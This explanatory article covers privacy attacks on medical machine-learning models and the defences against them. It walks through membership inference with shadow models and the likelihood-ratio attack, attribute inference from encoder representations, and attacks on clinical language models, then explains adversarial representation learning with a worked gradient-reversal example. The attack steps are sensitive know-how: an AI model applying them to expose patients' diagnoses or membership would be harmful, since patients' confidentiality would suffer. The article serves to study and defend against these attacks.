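# Protecting patients in medical machine learning: adversarial representation learning compared with differential privacy

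## What can a clinical model reveal, and about whom?

Medical machine learning uses patient records to train models that predict something about new patients, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The records are confidential, and hospitals normally remove names and identity numbers before training, but this does not make the trained model anonymous. In *Anonymization*, a review of privacy attacks and defences, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) group trained models with summary statistics as "aggregate data" and conclude that aggregation alone does not stop someone from learning about individuals. Adversarial representation learning and differential privacy, two defences that researchers have tried on clinical models, guard against different leaks.

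*Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* (Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network, built with records from Oxford University Hospitals, that predicts whether a newly arrived patient has COVID-19. The network takes twenty-three blood measurements and seven vital signs and predicts the PCR test result. All its layers except the last form the *encoder*, which turns the patient's record into a list of numbers called the *representation*. The last layer converts the representation into the prediction. A network for X-rays would work the same way, with an image as the input.

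A *training patient* is someone whose record the hospital used to train the network. A *query patient* is someone whose record a clinician runs through the trained network to get a prediction. One person can be both, but most query patients arrive after training. The model exposes the two groups in different ways.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack that aims to determine whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) sets out the usual form of the problem, in which the attacker has a record, can query the model, and must decide whether the model was trained on that record. Later papers turned this into a game. In the version in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), a referee trains a model, then flips a coin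 to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker guesses which it is. The attacker can do better than chance because models often make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on.

Even when an attacker already has a patient's record, learning that it was in the training set can reveal a diagnosis. Membership shows little beyond a visit if the hospital trained its network on everyone who came through the emergency department, but if it trained a drug-dosing model on the patients of its HIV clinic, membership shows that the person has HIV. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the real example of a published model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An insurer with someone's routine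 blood results but no diagnosis could in principle use that model to learn that the person has cancer.

How much the attacker must already know matters a good deal. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which tests large models trained on health records, treats membership inference as far more worrying if it works from a small part of a patient's record.

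### Attribute inference, in two forms

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker tries to learn a sensitive attribute of a person, such as age or ethnicity, from a model's features or outputs. Researchers use the term for two rather different situations.

In one type of attack, the attacker has most of a training patient's record but lacks one value. Yeom and colleagues cite the example of an attacker who wants the patient's genotype. The attacker completes the record with each possible value, queries the model with each version, and keeps the value that makes the model most confident in the patient's known outcome.

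Such an attacker may not learn anything from the model. Statisticians have for decades filled gaps in records by using correlations between columns, a practice called imputation, which requires no trained model of anyone's disease. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared attacks on models with imputation, using census data and Texas hospital records. For ethnicity in the hospital data, imputation was right 72% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common value. Three attacks that queried the model were right between 58% and 64% of the time. The only attack that did better than imputation, at 74%, multiplied the model's confidence by an imputation estimate, so most of its success came from the imputation.

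Such results can be measured against two baselines. Yeom and colleagues compare the attacker's success on training patients with success on people from the general population, which isolates the risk a person takes on by contributing a record. Jayaraman and Evans compare the attacker's success with and without the model. A model that has learned a correlation between a blood marker and a genotype can look harmless on the first measure and harmful on the second, because an attacker can use that correlation against anyone, including people who never gave the hospital any data. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can avoid this, since a model that generalises has by definition captured facts about the whole population. In their view, a developer can limit the extra exposure of training patients.

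In the other form of the attack, the target is a query patient and the attacker sees the representation. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, describe the steps:

1. The attacker collects records from other people whose sensitive attribute is known.
2. The attacker runs those records through the hospital's encoder and stores the resulting representations.
3. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier to predict the attribute from the representation.
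4. When the query patient's representation comes into view, the attacker feeds it to that classifier.

The attacker never sees the patient's record, and the patient's data need not have been used in training. Rohanian and colleagues study a closely related attack that they call "property inference", a term other authors use only for inferring facts about a training set as a whole.

### Why deleting the column does not help

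Dropping age, sex and ethnicity before training does not fully hide them. Rohanian and colleagues used thirty inputs that included none of the three, and trained attack networks to recover them from those inputs. They scored the attacks by AUC, the chance that the attacker ranks a random patient with the attribute above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 for sex, 0.89 for age (above or below 64) and 0.67 for ethnicity (white or non-white).

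The reasons are physiological. Healthy men and women have different normal ranges for common blood tests. Benign ethnic neutropenia, a harmlessly low count of one type of white blood cell, occurs mainly in certain ethnic groups. The inputs also include creatinine and eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories usually calculate from creatinine, age and sex, so eGFR retains some information from the deleted columns. Zhao, Tian and colleagues call this redundant encoding in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019).

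The encoder's output also retains this information. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to predict an index of mortality risk from the records of more than 55,000 patients, with age removed. From the network's representation of a patient, they could identify the correct age range out of nine 32.5% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common range.

Deleting a column cannot remove demographic information from an X-ray. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted simple linear classifiers to the representations that three ready-made image encoders produced of chest X-rays from Stanford. None of the encoders had been trained to predict demographics. Depending on the encoder, the classifiers' AUC was 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age group and 0.68 to 0.78 for self-reported race, which clinicians cannot read from the image.

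Adversarial representation learning aims to prevent a chosen attribute from being inferred from the representation of anyone whose record the encoder processes. Differential privacy aims to produce nearly the same model whether or not any one patient's record is in the training data.

### What the attacker can see

Which attack is possible depends on how the hospital releases its network.

| What the attacker sees | Release that exposes it | What the attacker can try |
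| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | A website or app that takes a record and returns a probability | Membership inference; a training patient's missing attribute |
| Representations | A network split between the hospital and an outside server, or a shared file of representations | A query patient's attributes |
| Training updates | Several hospitals training one network together and exchanging parameters | Inference about each hospital's training patients while training is still going on |
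| Full weights | A network that anyone can download | Everything possible with predictions, with no limit on queries, plus attacks that inspect the network's internal values |

An attacker who can see only a model's predictions is in the weakest position, but this access is the easiest to obtain. Knolle and colleagues describe an interface that accepts a chest X-ray and returns a prediction, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia. Their attack queries the target model with the patient's record only once, so an attacker can pass for an ordinary user. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* notes that many membership attacks need only the outputs, and that keeping the weights secret does not remove the risk.

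A hospital can run the encoder on its own machines and send the resulting representation to a company's server for the remaining computation. Engineers have proposed this split partly to protect privacy, because the raw record stays at the hospital, but Song and Shmatikov's attack defeats that purpose.

In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and shares only parameter updates. Sharing makes these updates visible to others, perhaps including an eavesdropper on the network. The records stay on site, but Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning gives no protection against attacks on the finished model.

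An attacker with the full weights has the most to work with, but can't learn anything about a particular query patient from them without also obtaining that patient's representation. The weights supply the encoder, which the attacker needs for step 2 of the attack above. Knolle and colleagues exclude attacks on weights from their study because they consider them unrealistic when a hospital deploys its model carefully. That seems right for a hospital's private service but less so for research models. Two of the models they attacked came from an open-source library of chest X-ray models, although they used only the models' predictions.

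### How to score an attack

Researchers most often report an attack's AUC, which can be badly misleading for membership attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everybody else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is useless. The first attack's AUC is barely above 0.5 because AUC averages over every threshold the attacker might use, including ones so loose that most accusations would be false.

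Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the false-positive rate (the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly names) at a very low value, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members whom the attacker correctly names). This suits medicine, where a cohort is small compared with the population around it. Among 1,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attacker with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10% names 500 members and 1,000 non-members, so most accusations are wrong. An attacker with rates of 5% and 0.1% names 50 members and 10 non-members, so five accusations in six are correct. Carlini and colleagues found that a simple attack with 60% accuracy on an image classifier had a true-positive rate of zero at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

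Knolle and colleagues go further and score each patient separately, since even a low false-positive rate pools everyone. They train 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and note each model's confidence (on a logit scale) for a given record. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that confidence, over the models that trained on the record ("in") and those that did not ("out"), then

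AUC for the record = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 2 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, the result is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. A patient with several records gets the highest of their scores, because exposing one record exposes the patient.

For attributes, Zhao and colleagues define the *inference advantage*. If A is the attribute, coded 0 or 1, and the attacker's guess is Â, the advantage is

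| Pr(Â = 1 given A = 1) − Pr(Â = 1 given A = 0) |,

the gap between how often the attacker answers "yes" for patients who have the attribute and for patients who do not. Zero means that the guess carries no information, and 1 means that it gives the attribute away entirely. The absolute value is there because an attacker who is reliably wrong need only reverse every answer. Yeom and colleagues use the same difference for membership, where it equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

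Accuracy is misleading here when most patients share one value. Suppose 950 of the hospital's 1,000 query patients are white and 50 are not. An attacker who ignores the representation and always answers "white" is right for 95% of patients but has an advantage of zero. A second attacker uses the representation, correctly flagging 40 of the 50 non-white patients and wrongly flagging 95 of the 950 white ones. This attacker has learned something from the representation and has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, but is right for only 895 patients, or 89.5%.

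Rohanian and colleagues count a network as private if an attacker is no more accurate than someone who always names the majority group. This rule does little to distort their results, because the largest majority in their data was 68% and they also report AUC. But for the 1,000 patients above, it would count the network as private even though four in five of the non-white patients were exposed.

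## How exposed are patients when a model has no defence?

### From pooled DNA to shadow models

The best-known early membership attack on medical data used published averages rather than a machine learning model. Genetics researchers used to publish the average frequency of each genetic variant among the patients in a study, assuming that averages over hundreds of people could not identify anyone. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer et al., 2008) showed that anyone holding a person's DNA profile could test whether that person was in the study. For each variant, the test measures whether the person's genotype is closer to the frequency among the study's patients or in a reference population. A single variant gives almost no evidence, but the small differences add up over many thousands of variants. The US National Institutes of Health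 then removed such averages from open access.

Shokri and colleagues asked the same question about trained models. An outsider doesn't know which patients' records a hospital used for training, so they can't observe how its model's outputs differ for those patients. The attacker in their study therefore trains imitations of the model, called *shadow models*, on records the attacker controls. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish members (records used in training) from non-members by the shadow models' confidence scores, and applies it to the hospital model's outputs.

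One test used records of hospital stays in Texas. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) reports that the attack caught 86% of members but, by the paper's calculation, also flagged about 39% of non-members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 69% of those flagged were members. If only one candidate in ten were a member, the same two rates would bring that share down to about 20%.

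### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single classifier for all records has an obvious weakness. Any competent model is confident about a textbook X-ray, whether or not it trained on that X-ray, so high confidence alone is poor evidence of membership. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, works out what confidence to expect for each record separately:

1. The attacker gathers records from a similar population and trains many models, half of them with the target patient's record and half without it.
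2. The attacker queries every model with the record, notes the probability p that the model gives to the correct diagnosis, and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). Scores on this scale roughly follow a normal curve.
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores of the "in" models and another to the scores of the "out" models.
4. The attacker queries the hospital's model, converts its answer to the same scale, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker names the patient as a member.

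For each of two invented patients, the hospital's model assigns a 94% probability to the correct diagnosis, which is a score of 2.75. All the curves have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Patient with an unusual X-ray | Patient with an ordinary X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score of "in" models | 3.0 (a probability of 95%) | 2.1 (89%) |
| Mean score of "out" models | 1.0 (73%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| Likelihood ratio at a score of 2.75 | about 400 | about 1.3 |
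| Chance of catching the patient, if a member, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 82% | 0.2% |

Models trained without the unusual X-ray rarely reach 94% confidence on it, so that score is strong evidence that the hospital's model trained on it. For the ordinary X-ray, 94% is a little high both for models that trained on it and for models that didn't, so the score provides almost no evidence either way.

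The likelihood ratio multiplies the attacker's starting odds. An attacker who gave each patient a 1% chance of being a member, or odds of 1 to 99, would raise that estimate to about 80% for the first patient and 1.3% for the second.

The attack takes a lot of computation because the attacker may have to train more than a hundred models. In a less demanding version, the attacker trains only "out" models and checks whether the hospital's model is suspiciously confident compared with them. A more recent variant, the Robust Membership Inference Attack, needs only one or two reference models because it also compares the target record with similar records.

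### Risk patient by patient

Knolle and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio attack in the most thorough audit of medical models so far, published in *Nature* in June 2026. They trained 200 small networks on each of seven clinical datasets, with about 1.5 million parameters per network. The last column below shows how well those networks performed their medical task on unseen data.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts | Task AUC |
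| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, Stanford) | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays, Boston) | 377,110 | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions | 0.85 |
| EMBED (mammograms, Atlanta) | 360,159 | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.94 |
| FairVision (retinal images, Harvard) | 28,542 | 28,542 | Eye disease and its stage | 0.82 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k (skin photographs) | 16,523 | Unknown | Benign, malignant or neither | 0.87 |
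| PTB-XL (electrocardiograms) | 21,799 | 18,869 | Heart conditions | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency records, Boston) | 418,007 | 201,213 | Admission to hospital | 0.82 |

Models that overfit, meaning they do much better on training data than on new data, are easy to attack. Knolle and colleagues took the usual precautions against overfitting. They randomly shifted and flipped most of the images during training, penalised large weights, and kept the version of each network that did best on unseen data. The networks came within a few percentage points of published results, although each had trained on only half the patients. The team shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time.

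In every dataset, the attack did little better than guessing across all records but was close to perfect for a small group of patients. These patients did not show up in the pooled results, even at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, which is a far stricter measure than plain AUC.

The measured risk also depended on how the team split the data. In early experiments they assigned individual records to the "in" and "out" groups at random, so when one of a patient's X-rays was left out, a similar one often stayed in the training set. This made patients with several records look safer than they were, so the team switched to including or excluding all of a patient's records together.

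Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker had only part of their record. In the emergency data, Knolle and colleagues kept only age, sex, main complaints, and the vital signs and urgency score from triage. For the electrocardiograms, they kept one of the twelve leads. The attacks were less successful overall, but some patients in both datasets still had high scores. The electrocardiogram result matters because many consumer watches record a single lead.

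Larger models exposed more patients. On the skin photographs, the smallest network left no patients with a score of 0.95 or higher, and a larger network of the same type left one in 10,000. A much larger vision transformer left one in 1,000 with 64-pixel images and one in ten with 128-pixel images. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so each photograph counts as a patient, and one in ten means roughly 1,650 photographs. The largest increase came from giving the same architecture higher-resolution images, so the number of parameters can't explain all of the rise. Knolle and colleagues also reused the training settings they had tuned for the small networks, and tuning them for the transformers might have lowered the risk to patients.

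The most exposed transformer was also much better at diagnosing skin conditions. To explain this, Knolle and colleagues draw on a theory that when a dataset contains many rare kinds of case, a model has to memorise its few examples of each to do well on new ones. They conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. On the Stanford X-rays, however, transformers increased the privacy risk and were worse at diagnosis than the simpler networks.

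To see who the exposed patients were, the team compared the 1% of records with the highest scores with the whole dataset. In the emergency data, records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in this group than in the whole dataset. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. Among the mammograms, scans with a finding suspicious of cancer were almost thirteen times as common in the highest-scoring group as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained to predict only breast density and never received the tumour findings. Scans of extremely dense breasts, which are also rare, were more than eight times as common.

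Small groups tended to be at the highest risk, and most of the large excesses in risk were in groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset. But the correlation between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, so small size is at most part of the reason. The comparisons by race in the mammogram data are hard to interpret because breast density differs between the groups and probably accounts for some of the gap.

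All these scores may be somewhat too high. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that models trained on patients from one fixed pool share many of those patients. The models are therefore more alike than models trained on fresh patients would be, and the "in" and "out" curves are too narrow. If each model uses a fraction r of the pool, the variance is multiplied by about 1 − r, which is one half in Knolle and colleagues' design. Full correction would lower a score of 0.99 to 0.95, and 0.95 to 0.88. The true correction is probably smaller, because some of the variation between models comes from random choices during training, which the shared pool doesn't affect. After correction, fewer patients would score above 0.95, but those with scores very close to 1 would remain highly exposed.

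### Health-record and language models

Attacks on two larger models that work with sequences or text exposed much less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* tested EHRMamba2, which takes a patient's history as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests and predicts the next ones. To test whether a patient's record was in the training data, the attack used the codes in it that the model rated least likely, on the theory that a model should give unusual codes a higher probability if it was trained on them. Across 10,000 samples, members of the training set scored slightly higher than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the attacker supplied 1,024 codes per person.

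The same paper tested whether the model would reveal stigmatised diagnoses. The researchers gave it the start of a patient's history, removed any codes directly related to the diagnosis, and had it generate possible continuations. With basic demographic details alone, the AUC for predicting an infectious disease, substance abuse or a mental health condition was 0.55 to 0.62. With fifty codes, it rose to 0.72 to 0.75.

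Much of what the model predicts is ordinary medical inference. It predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. More troublingly, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls and soon gone home, though nothing obvious in the record suggested that diagnosis. To test whether the model had memorised the diagnosis or inferred it, the researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the model still made the prediction. This test is crude because the risk of alcohol abuse varies with age. It would be more direct to compare the model with others trained without that patient, as the likelihood-ratio attack does.

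In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from held-out data, and measured how well the model predicted each answer. It did slightly better on the training pairs, which gave an attack AUC of 0.54. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 1.5% of the training pairs, compared with 1% for guessing. An attacker is unlikely to know the exact wording of a training question, so the team also tried paraphrases, which worked equally well. Attacks that focused on the least predictable words had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.55.

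These results make it unlikely that a simple attack could expose most of the patients in either model's training data. They can't rule out a small group of highly exposed patients, because both papers report averages and neither attack used reference models to adjust for how predictable each record was. Nemecek and colleagues also scored each question-and-answer pair separately, although many pairs can be about the same patient. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) found more leakage from earlier clinical language models when the attacker averaged the scores for all of a patient's notes.

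### Is the threat realistic?

Two 2026 papers from a research group in Tarragona argue that the field has exaggerated the danger. In one of them, Jebreel and colleagues critically reviewed thirteen well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They checked whether the target model avoided overfitting, whether its accuracy was close to the best published, whether at least 95% of the attack's claims that a record was in the training data would be correct if one in ten candidate records were, and whether the computation was practical for an attacker. No attack met all four conditions. Of the 50 combinations with a reported test accuracy, 38 used a model whose accuracy was more than 5% below the best published. Of the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used a model whose accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher on its training data than on new data.

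The review also argues that membership seldom reveals anything for certain. If a training set covers only part of a population, someone outside it may share the details that the attacker knows, so the patient can plausibly deny being in it. If it covers everyone, membership is no secret. This argument is good against an attacker who knows only a patient's age and postcode, but much weaker against one who has a chest X-ray or a full set of blood results, which hardly anyone else could match. It also doesn't help the patients of an HIV clinic, who need membership itself to stay secret. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership of such a dataset can violate privacy, but conclude that the threat is too weak to justify defences that reduce accuracy.

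The companion paper, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026), reran the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 shadow models. It used a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles to compare three models: one trained by the original recipe, one with stronger protection against overfitting, and one that had this protection and also started from a network pretrained on other images.

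| Target model | Accuracy on new images | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Correct accusations if 10% of candidates are members | Correct accusations if 1% are members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger protection against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, with pretraining | 97.0% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

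The last two columns come from a much stricter version of the attack, which aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Earlier papers usually set the threshold from the target model's scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker can't do. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues set the threshold from the shadow models alone, and the actual false-positive rate was often higher than 0.001%.

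They also repeated the whole experiment twelve times, changing only the random seed. The attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run, but only 367 in all twelve. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was steadier, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs.

Knolle and colleagues' patient-level results weaken part of this argument. Their small networks were protected against overfitting and came close to published accuracy, yet some patients were still exposed. Each patient's score also summarises 200 models trained on different halves of the data, so it doesn't depend on one lucky run. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that pretraining weakened the attack on everyday photographs, but the skin model that exposed one patient in ten in Knolle and colleagues' study had also been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary images. The first study used no medical data and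 the second did not isolate the effect of pretraining, so it is unclear how far pretraining protects patients.

The review's assumption that real training sets are large and diverse is a poor fit for medicine. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that hospital cohorts are often small and that models trained on them tend to memorise more.

Attacking a model no longer takes much computing power. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models, one trained on the Stanford images and the other on the Boston images, using a third public model as their only reference. They didn't train any models themselves, and their method runs on an ordinary computer. Over 50,000 X-rays, the attack AUC was 0.61 for the Stanford model and 0.65 for the Boston model. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so some of this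 success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

This low-compute attack did not achieve the near-perfect success that Knolle and colleagues found for individual patients. Their audit used 200 models, and they knew exactly who was in each training set. Their scores measure how much information the models leak about a patient, but an outsider would have to estimate the two curves from other data and would usually do worse.

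The sceptics' point about base rates also holds. For a patient with a score of 0.95 and equally wide "in" and "out" curves, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would detect membership about 22% of the time. If patients like this had a 10% chance of being members, 96% of accusations would be correct, but with a 1% chance only 69% would be.

An attacker targeting one person may start with better odds than that. In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georg Kaissis, a senior author of the study, says that an attacker needs access to the model, a record of the person (perhaps from a cyberattack), and computers running models based on similar data. Someone who has stolen a record from a hospital already knows that the patient went there, and may have only a few clinics to choose between.

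An outsider probably can't search a population and reliably identify the patients whose records trained a model. The more credible danger is to a particular person who has an unusual record and whom someone is already interested in. To find out which patients are vulnerable in this way, a hospital has to measure each one's risk before it releases the model.

### What undefended images reveal

Reading a patient's demographic attributes from a medical image is much easier than detecting whether the patient's data was used to train a model. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), Poplin and colleagues' network identified sex from photographs of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age to within about three years on average. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues predicted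 self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms.

No one has fully explained how the networks recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible clues, but body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of diseases each gave 0.61. Askari and Golnari note that the signal is hard to localise within the image, so a hospital can't simply crop or blur it out.

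These networks were trained specifically to predict the attribute from the image. An attacker who intercepts the output of a hospital's encoder has only the representation, and the encoder was usually trained for another purpose. Askari and Golnari's measurements on chest X-ray representations are closer to that situation. Sex was still almost fully recoverable, but the AUC for race was at most 0.78. Their classifiers were linear, so a more flexible attacker could do better.

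The health-record model, EHRMamba2, is an apparent exception. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* reports that classifiers given the model's representation of the first ten to fifty codes of a patient's history predicted stigmatised diagnoses no better than chance, with an AUC of around 0.5. But the model's own continuations predicted the same kinds of diagnosis with an AUC of up to 0.75, so the model must have encoded the information. The classifiers were probably too weak or were given the wrong representation.

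Attribute inference also affects far more people than membership inference, which works best on a minority of unusual training patients. An encoder that reveals sex with an AUC close to 1 does so for almost everyone whose representation an attacker obtains. Reducing overfitting makes members harder to detect because it narrows the gap between training patients and everyone else, but it is unlikely to prevent attribute inference. Sex and age show in the anatomy, and an encoder that works well on new patients will pick up those anatomical features in them too.

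## How does adversarial representation learning hide an attribute?

Ordinary training rewards an encoder for predicting the diagnosis but doesn't penalize it for revealing a patient's sex or age. Adversarial representation learning adds this penalty by training a second network, called the *discriminator*, to predict the protected attribute from the encoder's representation. Training adjusts the encoder to keep the diagnosis easy to predict while making the attribute hard to predict.

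### Origins

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used this method to make "censored" representations. In one test, on about 100,000 US hospital records, the network predicted whether a patient would be readmitted, and the discriminator tried to predict whether the patient was white. The aim was fairness, so they measured how differently the finished classifier treated white and non-white patients. They did not check whether a new attacker could recover race from the representation. In another test, they trained a network to remove printed text from photographs of faces, and suggested that the same approach could remove doctors' annotations from X-rays.

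The privacy method was inspired by one for a different problem. A network trained on one collection of data often does worse on another, for instance when it learns from synthetic images and then has to classify real photographs. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained a discriminator to guess which collection an example came from, and trained the encoder to make the discriminator fail. In the privacy method, the discriminator instead guesses the patient's sex or ethnic group.

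*Minimax Filter* (Hamm, 2016) applies the idea to attribute inference. A data owner looks for a transformation, or filter, that minimizes the accuracy of the strongest attacker. Hamm assumes that the training data are already public and that people apply the finished filter to their own data before releasing them. The filter therefore protects query patients, but its objective does not limit what the finished filter reveals about the training patients.

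### The objective

The encoder, the discriminator and the last layer of the diagnostic network (the *task head*) all train on one expression:

min over encoder and task head, max over discriminator, of L_task − λ · L_disc

L_task is the average loss on the diagnosis, and L_disc is the discriminator's average loss on the attribute. Both are usually cross-entropy, which for one patient is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. The discriminator increases the expression by lowering its own loss, which means predicting the attribute better. The encoder decreases the expression by lowering the diagnostic loss and raising the discriminator's loss. λ sets how much the discriminator's loss counts relative to the diagnostic loss.

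If a hospital doesn't yet know what the representation will be used for, it can replace the diagnostic loss with a reconstruction loss, which measures how well another network can rebuild the original record from the representation. Edwards and Storkey's objective can include both losses.

### One training step

Training software computes a *gradient* for each weight in a network, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. This lowers a loss, but the encoder has to raise one of its two losses. Ganin and colleagues solved this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the discriminator. A training step then goes as follows:

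1. **Forward pass.** The encoder turns a batch of records into representations. The task head computes the probability of the diagnosis from them, and the discriminator computes the probability of the attribute. The reversal layer passes the representations through unchanged.
2. **Two losses.** The software compares both sets of probabilities with the correct answers.
3. **Sign flip.** The software works backwards from each loss to find the gradients. When the discriminator's gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ and hands the result to the encoder.
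4. **Update.** Every weight moves against the gradient that reached it. The discriminator becomes better at predicting the attribute. The encoder, which received the flipped gradient, changes in the direction that makes the attribute harder to predict.

The gradient reversal layer has no weights and takes a few lines of code. The version that multiplies the gradient by −λ comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Ganin and colleagues instead multiply it by −1 and put λ in the loss. There, λ also scales the discriminator's updates, so a small λ slows its learning. Edwards and Storkey use no reversal layer and update the discriminator and the other networks in alternating steps.

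Here is one training step for an invented patient, a man with COVID-19. The encoder multiplies each of two measurements by a weight. Both measurements and both weights are 1, so the representation is (1, 1). The task head has weights (1, 0.5), and the discriminator, which predicts whether the patient is male, has weights (0, 1). Each of these two predictors multiplies the representation by its weights, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−s). λ and the step size are both 1 to keep the changes visible, though this step size is far larger than anyone would use in practice.

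| | Task head | Discriminator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gradient for the two numbers | (−0.18, −0.09) | (0, −0.27) |
| Gradient that reaches the encoder | (−0.18, −0.09) | (0, +0.27) |

Each gradient is the probability minus 1, multiplied by the weights. The two gradients that reach the encoder add up to (−0.18, +0.18). Because both measurements are 1, the encoder's weights have the same gradients as the two numbers in the representation, so the weights move to 1.18 and 0.82. The patient's new representation is (1.18, 0.82). With the old task head and discriminator, the probability of COVID-19 rises slightly to 0.83 and the probability that the patient is male falls to 0.69.

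The second number helps predict both the diagnosis and the patient's sex. The diagnostic loss alone would raise it by 0.09, and the reversed gradient would lower it by 0.27. If λ were below about 0.34, the diagnostic loss would have the larger effect and the number would rise.

The discriminator also updates in this step, to weights of (0.27, 1.27), and now gives the new representation a 0.80 probability of being male, which is higher than before the step. With only one patient, the discriminator can improve by raising its score for everyone. A real batch also contains women, and the reversed gradient pushes their second number up while it pushes the men's down. If training succeeds, the two groups overlap so much that no setting of the discriminator's weights can separate them.

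### Choosing λ and protecting several attributes

When λ is 0, the discriminator has no effect on the encoder, and the result is an ordinary diagnostic network. As λ grows without limit, diagnostic accuracy becomes negligible in the objective, and the encoder can satisfy the objective by giving every patient the same representation, which hides the attribute completely but makes diagnosis impossible.

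A larger λ does not always hide more. Zhao and colleagues used gradient reversal to hide gender in US census data while predicting income. The attacker's accuracy fell from 74% with λ at 0 to 67% with λ at 0.1, then stayed at 67% to 68% with λ at 1 and 5. About 67.5% of the people in the data belonged to the more common gender, so by this measure the attacker with λ at 0.1 already did no better than always guessing that gender. A later section covers how much a larger λ reduces diagnostic accuracy.

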